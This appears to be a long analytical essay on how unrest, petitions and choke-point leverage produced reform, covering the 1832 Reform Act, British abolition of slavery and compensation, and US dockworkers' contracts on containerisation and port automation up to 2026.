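### The Swing riots and the election of 1831

Before 1832 rich patrons chose the members of Parliament for many constituencies, and Liverpool was the only fast-growing industrial city outside London with its own seats. In November 1830 the Whigs, a party led by aristocrats who favoured limited reform, took office under Earl Grey. Their reform bill passed a crucial vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301 in March 1831. Grey then asked the king for a general election, which became in effect a referendum on the bill.

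Most of the Swing riots happened between this election and the previous one, held in the summer of 1830. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, used this timing to test whether the riots had won votes for reform. They mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. They then compared constituencies with similar past support for the Whigs, similar economies and similar voting rules. Each additional riot nearby was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the share of a constituency's seats won by the Whigs and their Radical allies.

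Across all the constituencies, that share rose by 13.7 points, from an average of 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of the rise to the riots, but their own averages imply about a third. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which at 0.47 points per riot comes to about 4.5 points.

The riots do not predict the results of the 1830 election, as they would if they had simply been more common where people already wanted reform, and riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect. The riots spread along the roads from Sevenoaks, in Kent, so Aidt and Franck also used each constituency's distance from there to isolate the riots' effect, much as Caprettini and Voth used clay soil to isolate the effect of threshing machines. This method, and another that paired similar constituencies, gave effects two to five times as large, enough to account for all of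 the Whigs' gain. Aidt, Leon and colleagues point out in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that, on these estimates, the reformers would have had no majority without the riots. The distance method assumes that nothing else connected with distance from Kent moved voters towards the Whigs that winter, which is plausible but cannot be proved.

The riots seem to have frightened voters more than they frightened members of Parliament. Voters in a market town may have seen the burning haystacks, whereas most members did not live in the places they represented. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, by Aidt and Franck, compares how members voted in March 1831 with what had happened in the areas they represented. Violence in towns had some influence on their votes, but violence in the countryside had none. Petitions and peaceful meetings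 mattered more than violence. So did self-interest, since members from counties that stood to gain seats were more likely to support the bill. The majority was only one vote, so the bill could have failed without any one of these influences.

These petitions succeeded where the handloom weavers' petitions to the same unreformed House had failed twenty years earlier. The weavers had asked members to give up a principle they believed in for the sake of people who could not vote. The reform petitioners had wealthy middle-class supporters, and many members already had their own reasons to agree with them.

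Other evidence of fear is more doubtful. The interest rate on British government debt rose before the Act and fell after it passed. Some economists read this as a sign that investors had feared a revolution, but Broadstreet's *Suffrage Reform and Financial Volatility* objects that such studies often overlook the influence of foreign markets and changes of government.

Historians also often quote Grey, who told the House of Lords in November 1830 that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity for revolution". Acemoglu and Robinson use the line as evidence for their theory. But Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, found that they had misdated it and combined it with a remark from another occasion. Osborne also argues that by "revolution" Grey meant sweeping changes such as universal suffrage, rather than an uprising. The rest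 of the speech partly supports this reading, although Grey also spoke of avoiding "violent disturbance", and on either reading he was offering a small reform to avoid a large change.

### Who got the vote, and when

The reform was small. It gave seats to the industrial cities and raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, mostly by adding middle-class men. The farm labourers who had rioted did not get the vote.

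Some working-class radicals foresaw this. Osborne reproduces an article from the *Poor Man's Guardian* of November 1831, which compares the government to a rich man who owes a sovereign (a gold coin worth a pound) to each of twenty people. They pester him until he pays the five strongest and cleverest in full, on condition that they help him keep the other fifteen away. The five represent the middle class and the fifteen represent the workers. Supporters of the bill called it a first instalment, but the writer replied that workers would receive "ABSOLUTELY NOTHING".

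The parable exposes a weakness in Acemoglu and Robinson's use of the 1832 Reform Act. In their model, a reform that leaves the poor a minority of voters does not commit the elite to continuing the handouts, so the Act should not have satisfied the poor. It may have prevented a revolution by dividing the opposition, which left the labourers without allies who could have led one. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that adding a middle class to the model would allow for gradual reform, but they do not work this out.

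The later Acts fit the model better. The Chartists, a mass working-class movement, campaigned for the vote in the 1830s and 1840s without success. Lord John Russell proposed several modest extensions in the 1850s, when the country was calm, and the Commons rejected them. A sharp economic downturn followed, and in July 1866 a reform meeting in London's Hyde Park turned into a riot. The Reform Act of 1867 increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million and made working-class voters the majority in every urban constituency. Farm labourers gained the vote in large numbers only in 1884, 54 years after the Swing riots began. The remaining men and most women over 30 gained it in 1918, and younger women in 1928.

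These voters eventually got much of what earlier petitioners had asked for. Parliament committed itself to schooling for all children in 1870 and made it free in 1891, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927. Between 1906 and 1914 a Liberal government introduced state pensions, health and unemployment insurance, and minimum wages in some trades, a century after the cotton weavers had asked for a minimum wage. Voting rights were only part of the reason for these changes, since the country had also grown much richer.

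Reform also seems to have encouraged people to ask for more. In *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?*, Aidt and Leon-Ablan (2025) find that activism and reform strengthened each other in England and Wales after 1832. If so, the writer in the *Poor Man's Guardian*, though right about what the Act gave workers, was perhaps too gloomy about where it would lead.

### Revolutions abroad

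*Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) tests whether fear of revolution usually leads to wider voting rights, which one country's history cannot show. Strikes and riots at home are a poor measure of that fear, since whatever causes them may also cause reform. The paper therefore looks at revolutions in other countries, which can inspire radicals and alarm rulers even if nothing at home has changed. In March 1848, for example, the king of Denmark watched revolutions spread through Vienna and Berlin and made concessions before the crowds outside his palace turned violent.

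Aidt and Jensen listed 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and based their main analysis on the 16 largest. In some calculations, they gave more weight to revolutions in nearby countries and in countries with related languages. They examined the share of men who could vote in 12 Western European countries, and the timing of reforms in a wider group of 21. One more revolution in Europe was associated with a rise of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries. It was also associated with 75% higher odds of a reform, which would raise a 10% chance of reform in a given year to about 16%.

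These figures allow for differences in income, education, urbanisation, inequality and war, among other things, but they are still correlations. A revolution abroad could spread democratic ideals as well as fear, and the two effects are hard to separate using statistics on voting rights. The Swedish case points to fear. In 1917 Swedish Conservatives blocked a bill for full male suffrage. They had already heard the moral case for democracy many times when they gave way in November 1918, after revolutions in Russia and Germany and amid mass protests at home.

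Roger Congleton, an economist whom Aidt, Leon and colleagues quote, objects that European countries nearly always adopted such reforms through their existing constitutional procedures, and that many large demonstrations achieved nothing obvious. The first point is compatible with the theory, in which the elite acts early to prevent a revolution. The second is a fair warning that unrest can raise the chance of reform without making it likely. In Aidt and Jensen's version of the model, the elite can repress the poor instead, and does so whenever repression costs it less than democracy would. In the example above, losing 4.8 a year for ever costs each rich person 48 in today's terms, so the rich would give up as much as three years' income to avoid that loss.

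The vote is also less permanent than it is in the model. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, then took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850. Italy, Germany, Austria, Spain and Portugal all abandoned democracy between the world wars. An elite that recovers enough power can take the vote back, although this is harder than stopping a handout.

### Other reasons to share power

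Some members of the elite may have wanted reform for its own sake. In a theory proposed by the economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico, politicians who answer to a few voters can win them over with jobs and favours. With many voters this becomes too expensive, so it makes more sense to offer things everyone uses, such as clean water. Members of the elite who gained little from the favours might therefore have preferred a larger electorate. The reform of town government in 1835 and the growth of schooling after 1870 fit this theory, but they fit Acemoglu and Robinson's equally well, since poor voters also wanted schools. Lizzeri and Persico's theory is harder to reconcile with the 1850s, when cities were growing fast and the Commons still saw no need for reform.

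Parties also competed for voters. In 1866 the Conservatives helped to defeat a Liberal reform bill. A year later their leader in the Commons, Benjamin Disraeli, carried a more radical one, perhaps hoping that grateful workers would vote Conservative. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt this, because the Act increased the number of voters by 145% in the towns, where the Conservatives were weak, but by only 45% in the counties, where they were strong. The Conservatives also lost the election of 1868, though that does not prove they hadn't hoped to win it. Acemoglu and Robinson think both parties saw reform as inevitable and each wanted to control the details. If so, pressure from outside Parliament put reform on the agenda, and party rivalry shaped its terms.

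The rival explanation most relevant to the dispute between power and moral argument is what Acemoglu and Robinson call the "Enlightenment view", that the elite's values changed and it came to see the exclusion of most people as unjust. They reject this explanation for workers mainly because of the timing. Educated Europeans had known the arguments of Rousseau and Paine since the early nineteenth century, yet reform came decades apart in different countries and tended to follow unrest. This is a strong argument that conscience was not enough by itself, but a weaker one that it didn't help, because people who already half believe that a demand is just may give in to it sooner and repress it less.

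Acemoglu and Robinson accept the Enlightenment view in one case, the enfranchisement of British women. The suffragettes smashed letter boxes, cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations, but they could not have overthrown the state, so Acemoglu and Robinson think that changing attitudes mattered more. They add that giving women the vote was unlikely to move much money from the rich to the poor. If they are right, the clearest success of moral argument came where the elite had the least to lose. The suffragette leader Emmeline Pankhurst credited force, calling terrorism "the only argument that parliament understands".

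## The British campaign against slavery

Slavery was a harder test of moral argument than votes for women, because Britain had much more to lose. Between 1791 and 1805 British ships carried 52% of the enslaved Africans who crossed the Atlantic, and British colonies, which depended on slave labour, produced more than half of the world's sugar. These figures come from *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999), a study of what Britain gave up by acting against slavery. Most of the campaigners had nothing to gain, and some expected to lose money. The people they wanted to free lived thousands of miles away and had no vote.

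The campaign had two stages. Until 1807 campaigners tried to end the slave trade, in which traders bought people in Africa and shipped them to the Americas. From 1823 they demanded freedom for the people British colonists already held in slavery. Parliament agreed in 1833, when the colonists held more than 800,000 people.

### Petitions and sugar

By the middle of the eighteenth century most Britons thought slavery was wrong, but before the 1780s hardly anyone pressed Parliament to act. Quakers began to change this in 1783, when 273 of them signed the first petition to the House of Commons against the slave trade. A small Quaker group also placed articles in newspapers across England, often anonymously, so that readers would not think only Quakers cared about slavery. The historian Christopher Brown, quoted in *Blood-Stained Sugar*, a chapter of the book *Moral Commerce*, says the group was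 trying to create the appearance of a public consensus more than two years before one existed.

In 1787 Quakers and Anglican allies founded a national society. Thomas Clarkson, one of the Anglicans, travelled more than 30,000 miles in seven years to gather evidence for Parliament. Local committees also used the evidence. Abolitionists in Plymouth used a description from the parliamentary hearings to make a diagram of people packed between the decks of the slave ship *Brookes*. According to Huzzey's *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning*, the diagram became the campaign's best-known image.

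The main work of the local committees was to collect signatures. Kaufmann and Pape give these totals:

| Year | Demand | Petitions | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | End the British slave trade | 102 | probably over 60,000 |
| 1791–92 | End the British slave trade | 519 | about 390,000 |
| 1814 | Make other countries end theirs | no figure | 750,000 |
| 1833 | Free the enslaved in British colonies | 5,020 | nearly 1.5 million |

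The signatures on the petitions of 1791–92 equalled nearly a fifth of the adult male population. *Popular Politics and British Anti-Slavery* (Oldfield, 1998) puts the number of signatures slightly higher, at 400,000. People remarked at the time that more Britons had signed than had voted for the Parliament they were petitioning.

Petition numbers are a rough guide to conviction. Huzzey describes the 1814 campaign as abolitionism at its safest, because even Caribbean slave owners could support a demand that France give up its slave trade. Most of the original petitions to the Commons no longer exist, so historians cannot check how many signatories had a commercial interest in the outcome. But some clearly signed against their own interest. In 1789, for example, 769 Sheffield cutlers told Parliament that they wanted the slave trade abolished even though they expected to lose exports to Africa.

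The Commons rejected abolition in April 1791. That July William Fox, a Baptist printer, published a pamphlet urging people to give up sugar from the West Indies. Fox calculated that a family using five pounds a week could prevent the enslavement or murder of one person by abstaining for 21 months. Printers produced at least 250,000 copies, and Clarkson estimated that 300,000 people joined the boycott. Later pamphlets appealed especially to women, who could not vote but presided over the tea table. The boycott probably did more to recruit supporters than to hurt planters. Clarkson thought that people who gave up sugar might also sign petitions, and a large petition drive followed in 1792.

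### Sixteen years of votes

William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, could usually count on about thirty members of the Commons who opposed slavery out of religious conviction. People called them the Saints. The planters and slave merchants had a similar number of dependable supporters, and most members belonged to neither side.

In 1792 the Commons voted only for "gradual" abolition, and the House of Lords shelved the matter. Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, blames Dundas, the home secretary, and calls him a "great delayer". The chapter quotes an inscription, agreed in 2020, that attributes the enslavement of more than half a million Africans to Dundas's actions. That places a lot of blame on one man, since others also worked for delay. In 1799 the Duke of Clarence, a son of George III, presented nine petitions from merchants and planters to the Lords (*Royal Attitudes to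 the Atlantic Slave Trade and Abolition*, 2023). Jamaica's assembly thanked him with a silver-gilt dinner service.

The French Revolution did more damage. Revolutionary France abolished slavery, and British conservatives began to treat abolition as a French idea. The government arrested reformers and banned meetings of more than fifty people, but left alone the religious groups the campaign depended on. Wilberforce kept introducing bills without success. One passed the Commons in 1804 by 69 votes to 36, as Discovering Bristol's *The final years of campaigning* records, but got no further than the Lords.

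Several obstacles then disappeared quickly. Napoleon had restored slavery in the French colonies in 1802, so opposing slavery became patriotic. Defenders of the slave trade had long argued that merchant ships sailing to the West Indies trained sailors for the navy. The historian Petley thinks this argument lost much of its force after Britain's naval victory at Trafalgar in 1805 and the revolution in Haiti, where enslaved people had defeated the French. Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, adds that British politicians expected the United States to end slave imports soon and did not want it to get the moral credit. In 1806 a new government willing to make abolition its policy took office.

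That government began with a bill to stop British traders from supplying foreign colonies with slaves. The bill would end between two-thirds and three-quarters of the British slave trade. After sixteen years of moral argument in Parliament, its supporters publicly appealed to self-interest, defending the bill as a way of weakening Britain's competitors. According to Discovering Bristol, few of the trade's defenders noticed the bill's real effect, but Kaufmann and Pape think the pretence fooled nobody. When an opponent accused Lord Grenville, the prime minister, of disguising abolition as national interest, Grenville said that if so he would be glad "not of the disguise, but of the abolition". Parliament passed the bill, which was the decisive step, and banned the rest of the trade in 1807.

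Abolition was also less of a threat to the governing class than most other reforms. Widening the franchise put its hold on Parliament at risk, whereas ending the slave trade would mainly affect people overseas. Conservatives could give way on slavery to look responsive while refusing other reforms. Four years after voting to end the slave trade, the same unreformed House turned down the cotton weavers' appeal.

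### Had slavery stopped paying?

The best-known case against a moral explanation comes from Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago. Williams argued in 1944 that the sugar colonies were already in decline and that ending slavery served the interests of British capitalism. If he was right, Britain gave up slavery when it no longer needed it. The New York Review of Books describes the issue, in a phrase from the philosopher John Stuart Mill, as whether "the spread of moral convictions" can sometimes prevail over material interests.

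In *Econocide* (1977), Drescher replied that British slavery was at the height of its potential in 1807 and that public mobilisation forced Parliament to act against the country's economic interests. The trade figures support this. The West Indies' share of British overseas trade peaked at 21% in 1803–07, and the Atlantic sugar colonies had a record year in 1805. Over the 35 years after abolition, British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly 25%, while production in rival slave economies more than tripled. Kaufmann and Pape regard Williams's decline theory as discredited.

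The theory fits 1833 somewhat better than 1807, because British planters were in decline by 1833. Petley dates their difficulties from the 1780s, and historians still disagree about when and why they declined. But the abolition of the slave trade in 1807 contributed to this decline, because rivals could still import enslaved workers and British planters could not.

After emancipation, sugar grown by free workers in the British colonies cost more than slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil, so Parliament protected it with high duties on foreign sugar. From 1835 to 1846 these duties cost British consumers at least £5 million a year. A government that proposed to remove the colonies' advantage fell in 1841, largely because its opponents turned the debate into one about slavery. Parliament equalised the duties in 1846, which benefited British consumers but increased the demand for enslaved workers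 in Brazil and Cuba.

### Jamaica and the election of 1832

Campaigners had expected planters to treat their slaves better once they could no longer buy new ones. The planters did not, so in 1823 the campaigners began to demand emancipation. By 1831 they had 1,300 local societies. Enslaved people in the colonies were also taking complaints to magistrates, and the case files reached London, where abolitionists used them as evidence.

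At the end of 1831 enslaved people in Jamaica rose in revolt. Militias led by planters killed hundreds of black people, burned Baptist and Methodist churches and tried to court-martial two missionaries. The revolt made continued slavery look dangerous, and Thomas Buxton, who had succeeded Wilberforce as leader in the Commons, warned in 1832 that without emancipation there would be a civil war in the colonies. The reprisals also outraged British Baptists and Methodists, who already formed the core of the antislavery movement. Fear and sympathy both strengthened support for emancipation, and the votes of members of Parliament do not show how much each contributed.

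The Reform Act of 1832 then gave those churchgoers much more power. Baptists, Methodists and other Protestants outside the Church of England, known as Dissenters, made up about 21% of the new electorate, although their three largest groups contained only about 6% of adults. Abolitionists asked candidates to promise to vote for emancipation, and one of their journals published a national list of "pledged" and "irredeemable" candidates. Between 140 and 200 pledged candidates won seats. The number of committed supporters of the planters in the Commons fell from between 35 and 56 in the mid-1820s to between 12 and 19.

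Even this Parliament needed pressure to act. In April 1833 Buxton had to threaten to introduce his own motion before the government would set a date for a bill. The petitions of May 1833 carried almost twice as many signatures as there were voters in Britain, and more than three hundred delegates from local societies marched to Downing Street. Parliament abolished slavery that summer.

### Who got the money

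The Act gave slave owners £20 million, or about £25 for each enslaved person. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) puts the payment at about 5% of a year's national output and notes that the government finished repaying the debt only in 2015. The enslaved received nothing and had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" for another five to seven years, supposedly to prepare them for freedom.

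Marginal Revolution defends the payment to slave owners as the only practical and peaceful way to end slavery. Wilberforce, on his deathbed, thanked God that England was willing to pay it. Most abolitionists had opposed it because they did not accept that anyone could own a person. The planters had fewer than twenty dependable members in the Commons and could hardly have blocked emancipation alone. But wealthy members of both parties disliked any precedent for taking property without payment, and the bill needed their votes. The campaigners' moral argument won abolition, but it did not convince Parliament that the victims, rather than the owners, deserved compensation.

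Apprenticeship lasted only until 1838. Owners treated apprentices no better than slaves, and the apprentices no longer wanted to work under coercion. Campaigners told the public that the country had paid for freedom and not received it. In March 1838 a motion to end apprenticeship at once won 215 of 484 votes in the Commons, although the leaders of both parties opposed it. After more meetings and petitions, the government gave way, and apprenticeship ended that August.

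### The price of suppression

Britain also tried to stop other countries' slave ships. The navy at first kept fewer than ten ships off West Africa, but had about thirty there by the mid-1840s. Economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, cited by Marginal Revolution, find that the patrols used over 14% of the fleet at their peak, captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. From 1811 to 1850, slave ships carried an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic each decade, so the patrols freed about as many people as traders shipped in three years. The historian Lester objects to the word "freed" because officials then "disposed" of the people taken off the ships.

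Treaties against the slave trade helped less than campaigners hoped. In *Slave Trade on Trial*, Martinez considers treaties and the courts that enforced them essential to ending the trade, but for decades slave traders could escape many of the treaties by changing flags. The largest single fall in the trade came after Brazil banned slave imports in 1850. British warships had just entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, which suggests that coercing a government achieved more than chasing ships at sea.

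Kaufmann and Pape estimated the cost of the campaign by adding up the losses to people in Britain and averaging them over the sixty years from 1808 to 1867.

| Loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
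| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |
| Total as published | 1.78% |

The eight items actually add up to 1.95%. The difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the supplies to slave traders. Kaufmann and Pape also count about 5,000 British deaths, mostly from disease.

Lester found that supporters of a naval memorial had wrongly cited the headline figure as the cost of the West Africa patrols. The naval, diplomatic and legal effort together cost only 0.05%. The first three items, which the government paid for, total 0.22%, about the same share of income as rich countries gave between 1975 and 1996 in development aid that did not have to be spent on the donor's goods. Most of the remainder is money Britain would have made by continuing to trade in slaves and use their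 labour, so the estimate depends on Drescher's claim that slavery would have stayed profitable. Lost income is still a real sacrifice, but it is less visible than a tax, and people may tolerate it more easily.

Members of Parliament knew that the patrols were expensive, and several tried to end them. Gwee and Tan examined the votes on these attempts and found that ideology was the main reason members supported the patrols. Kaufmann and Pape put more weight on elections. From 1835 to 1857, the gap between the two main parties in the national vote was never more than 16 percentage points. This was smaller than the Dissenters' share of the electorate, so neither party could safely offend them. Members who shared the Dissenters' beliefs would have voted the same way as members who feared losing their votes.

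### Which moral arguments worked

Kaufmann and Pape think the campaigners persisted because of their beliefs and won because of party politics. Many Dissenters believed that God would punish England for slavery. They also resented English law, which had long made them pay for the Anglican Church and kept them out of universities and many public offices. They saw the bishops, the aristocracy and the planters as parts of one corrupt system, so for them ending slavery was part of reforming their own country. Their motives were less purely altruistic than admirers of the campaign suggest, but few of them stood to make money from it.

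Politicians usually build coalitions by trading votes on different issues. The Saints would not compromise on slavery and agreed on little else, so they had nothing to trade. A party that helped them took on the burden of their programme and got only the credit for supporting a popular cause. Kaufmann and Pape call this arrangement a "saintly logroll". They expect such deals when rulers feel insecure, when the cause would make them look more legitimate without threatening their power at home, and when the campaigners can work with more than one party. They acknowledge that their theory, which they built on the British case, needs testing on others.

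American abolitionists exchanged literature with British abolitionists and also made a moral case, but American slave owners had far more wealth and political power than their British counterparts, and it took a war to defeat them. British slave owners were rich but few, and most of their property was overseas. Moral argument succeeded against them partly because they were weak in Britain, where the decision was made.

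Of the three routes for moral argument, changing the minds of the powerful contributed least. It produced about thirty committed members of the Commons, who kept the issue before Parliament but could not pass a law. Winning over third parties contributed most. The British public had no need to care about people in Jamaica, but once enough of them did, petitions and later votes made slavery politically risky to defend. Shared religious belief held the movement together from 1787 to 1838, through defeats that would probably have ended a campaign based on its members' material interests.

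The public's sacrifice is hard to explain by force, because enslaved people who could threaten planters in Jamaica had no way to make a Sheffield cutler give up exports. The planters held out until they were heavily outnumbered in Parliament, and then received compensation.

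## Dockworkers, containers and automated ports

Unlike British abolitionists, who had to persuade others to put pressure on slave owners, dockworkers can apply pressure themselves. They work at a choke point, where a few people can stop a large flow of goods. In November 2026 about 250 watchmen, who check trucks and staff entering the terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach, authorised a strike. They were about 2% of their union's workforce there, but they guarded terminals that handle more than half of the two ports' cargo, according to employers' figures in MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026). Thousands of other dockworkers might also have refused to cross their picket line. MyNewsLA's *Security Workers Reach Deal, Averting Strike at LA, Long Beach Ports* (2026) reports a tentative agreement on 21 November, the day the old contract expired.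 The employers' last reported offer would have raised a full-time watchman's average pay from more than $170,000 a year to $198,000.

A port stoppage costs more with every hour. *Dockworkers walked off 36 ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts* (Rojas, 2026) compares a container port to a queue. When the cranes stop, ships cannot leave the quay, later ships cannot reach it, and containers pile up on land. Employers therefore have very poor alternatives while a strike lasts. Machines and rival ports can give them better ones, but these take years to build, so dockworkers have the most leverage before the machines arrive.

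### The 1960 agreement

Dockworkers on the American Pacific coast sold some of that leverage in advance. On 18 October 1960 the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (to use its present name) and the Pacific Maritime Association, which represents employers, signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966) describes what the union gave up:

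- A limit of 2,100 pounds on each sling load, the bundle of cargo that a crane lifts at once. The limit survived only where dockworkers still built and moved the loads by hand.
- Multiple handling. Dockworkers had been entitled to put arriving cargo down on the pier and move it to another pallet before anyone loaded it.
- Large gangs. Eight men had usually worked at each hatch of a ship, four of them resting while the other four worked. The new minimum was four, with extra men for cargo moved by hand.
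- Opposition to labour-saving machinery.

In return, employers promised $5 million a year for five and a half years. With the $1.5 million they had already paid, this made a $29 million fund. The deal was cheap for employers, at about $300 a year for each of the 16,428 people the union had on the Pacific docks in 1958. The fund paid for early retirement, lump sums at normal retirement, and extra death and disability benefits. It also guaranteed a minimum weekly income if mechanisation reduced a man's hours, and the agreement ruled out layoffs caused by automation.

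The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) limited the guarantee to "present fully registered" men, "minus attrition". This covered only the permanent workforce, excluding casual and probationary workers, and the number of people covered could only fall. The guarantee did not apply if hours fell because trade was bad, and benefits would shrink if the fund ran short. If dockworkers stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day from the fund. The union had given up its old work rules and much of its freedom to use the ports as a choke point.

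### When the containers came

Trade boomed in the early 1960s, partly because of the Vietnam War, and the fund still held $13 million in 1966. According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history, the union voted to pay $1,200 each to 10,000 full-time dockworkers. A new agreement raised the retirement lump sum to $13,000 but dropped the weekly guarantee.

Containers let a crane move in one lift what gangs of dockworkers had once carried piece by piece, and they raised productivity most sharply in the late 1960s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977) shows that the Pacific workforce had fallen to 11,401 by 1975, 31% below its 1958 level. The union and the employers had jointly restricted hiring, which reduced the harm to regular workers by keeping new ones out.

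In July 1971 about 15,000 dockworkers walked out, closing the Pacific ports for a total of 134 days, with a break under a court injunction. The main dispute was over who would pack and unpack containers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969—July 1975*. This work could now be done in a warehouse miles from the ship, where the workers mostly belonged to another union, the Teamsters.

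The settlement of February 1972 brought back a weekly guarantee, with 36 hours' pay for fully registered workers and 18 for probationary ones. Employers also agreed to pay $1 a ton on containers that outsiders packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port. But a federal judge struck down that charge in May, and a federal anti-inflation board cut the first year's pay rise from 72 cents an hour to 42. The dockworkers recovered the other 30 cents only in 1974, after wage controls ended. They could stop cargo at the quay, but this gave them much less power over work that had moved inland, and a strike could not easily reverse a court ruling.

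### Guaranteed pay on the Atlantic coast

A separate union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), represents dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. In 1958 its New York members refused to handle containers that non-members had packed. Arbitrators later ordered the city's employers to pay a royalty of 35 cents to $1 on each ton of containerised cargo, to compensate members for lost work.

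Employers still wanted smaller gangs. After several strikes, including one that lasted 39 days in the winter of 1962–63, dockworkers accepted them in exchange for guaranteed annual pay. The standard New York gang shrank from 20 men to 17 by October 1967, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology North Atlantic Longshoremen 1934-71* (1972). New York dockworkers who had worked at least 700 hours in the previous year were guaranteed 1,600 hours' pay a year, whether or not there was work. In 1969 this rose to 2,080 hours, or 40 hours a week all year. The Pacific guarantee of 1972 was 1,872 hours.

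Other Atlantic ports were less generous. Hampton Roads, in Virginia, began with 1,600 hours in 1969, while Boston offered 2,080 but excluded anyone hired after October 1968. Mahoney, a federal appeals judge who later heard a case about the New York scheme, said it was meant to relieve the "widespread unemployment" that came with containers.

The scheme protected incomes without preserving jobs. The ports of New York and New Jersey employed 35,000 dockworkers in the 1950s, but Capital & Main later counted 3,500, who moved much more cargo. Containers therefore gave each remaining worker more leverage, at least until machines could run a port without workers, because each could hold up more than ten times as much trade as before. Handloom weavers, by contrast, lost leverage as their trade declined, because merchants could always find another weaver.

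### Ports that lost their trade

A choke point gives dockworkers leverage only if the cargo has to pass through it. San Francisco's docks lost business to Oakland, across the bay, which had room for containers and had invested heavily in cranes to handle them. The move hurt San Francisco more than it hurt the union, because the federal labour board had treated the whole Pacific coast as a single bargaining unit since 1938, so the same contract applied in both cities.

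Atlantic dockworkers had no such protection, because each port signed its own agreement. In late 1968 the ILA turned down an offer for New York mainly because it would have let firms in other ports send their containers through New York, reducing jobs in those ports. The union had already struck for a single contract in 1956, but a federal court had stopped it from insisting on one. Its master contract now covers container work in every port from Maine to Texas where the employers' ships call, which makes it much harder for employers to escape a strike by sending ships to the next port.

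### The strike of October 2024

The previous contract expired on 30 September 2024. The union struck from 1 to 3 October, shutting 36 ports to container traffic for the first time since the 1970s. According to S&P Global (2023), the negotiations covered 45,000 dockworkers. FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract* gives 24,000, but counts only those handling containers at 14 ports.

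The strike ended with an agreement to raise the top hourly rate by 62% over six years, from $39 to $63, provided the two sides settled everything else by 15 January 2025. Automation was much harder to settle. Angell (2024) reported in *Zero automation tolerance* that the union broke off talks in November because employers had proposed to allow semi-automated equipment.

Joe Biden and Donald Trump both helped the union. A 1947 law lets the government ask a court to suspend a strike for 80 days if the strike threatens national health or safety. By 1968 presidents had used the law's emergency procedure in seven Atlantic dock disputes. Biden did not ask a court to suspend the 2024 strike, which came five weeks before a presidential election, so employers faced its full cost. In December Trump, by then president-elect, publicly sided with the union and argued that the savings from automating ports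 did not justify the harm to dockworkers.

The two sides reached a deal on 8 January 2025, and both credited Trump with making an agreement on automation possible, according to Maritime Professional's *U.S. Dockworkers Ratify New Six-year Contract*. Both had reason to flatter an incoming president, so their thanks are weak evidence that the statement mattered much. It did give employers reason to expect little help from the new administration if the union struck again. Union members approved the contract in February with 99% in favour.

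### The automation terms

Article XI of the *Master Contract* of USMX, the employers' alliance, bans fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment until 30 September 2030. It defines "fully-automated" narrowly, as "devoid of human interaction", so a crane that does most of its own work is allowed if a person takes part.

Further rules cover machines that still need people. Employers may not use remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships. They may use remotely operated cranes in the storage yard, but each new one must have its own operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. When the terminal is serving only ships, local negotiators decide the number of operators.

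The union can delay other new technology but not veto it. An employer must give notice and negotiate locally for up to 120 days. If that fails, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter, and an arbitrator then makes a binding decision. The union can demand an independent audit of any technology introduced this way. A terminal that breaks the rules must pay $10,000 a day into a fund for local dockworkers, and if it refuses to admit the violation, the union may stop work there.

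The previous contract had also banned full automation. Fortune (2025) reported that the new terms gave ports more room to modernise in exchange for more definite promises about staffing. Matt Leech, who runs the terminal company Ports America, described the ban to an industry conference as "literally no robots doing the work" (Lloyd's List).

The contract permits semi-automated cranes. The Port of Virginia planned to add 36 of them to the 116 it already had, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. One operator per crane is better for the union than one operator for several, but it still means fewer jobs than in a yard without semi-automation. In September 2026 Rojas summed up the contract as banning "only the cranes that need nobody at all". The contract's effect on jobs will vary by port, since every technology agreement and arbitration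 award applies to a single port or terminal.

The Pacific coast shows how hard it is for a union to recover a right it has sold. Later contracts there allowed automated terminals, and in a letter to the Port of Los Angeles, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) cited the 1960 agreement as part of the same tradition. In 2023 the union won a rule on how many mechanics automated terminals must employ, but S&P Global judged the union less successful in offsetting its earlier concessions.

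### A good exit, but what future?

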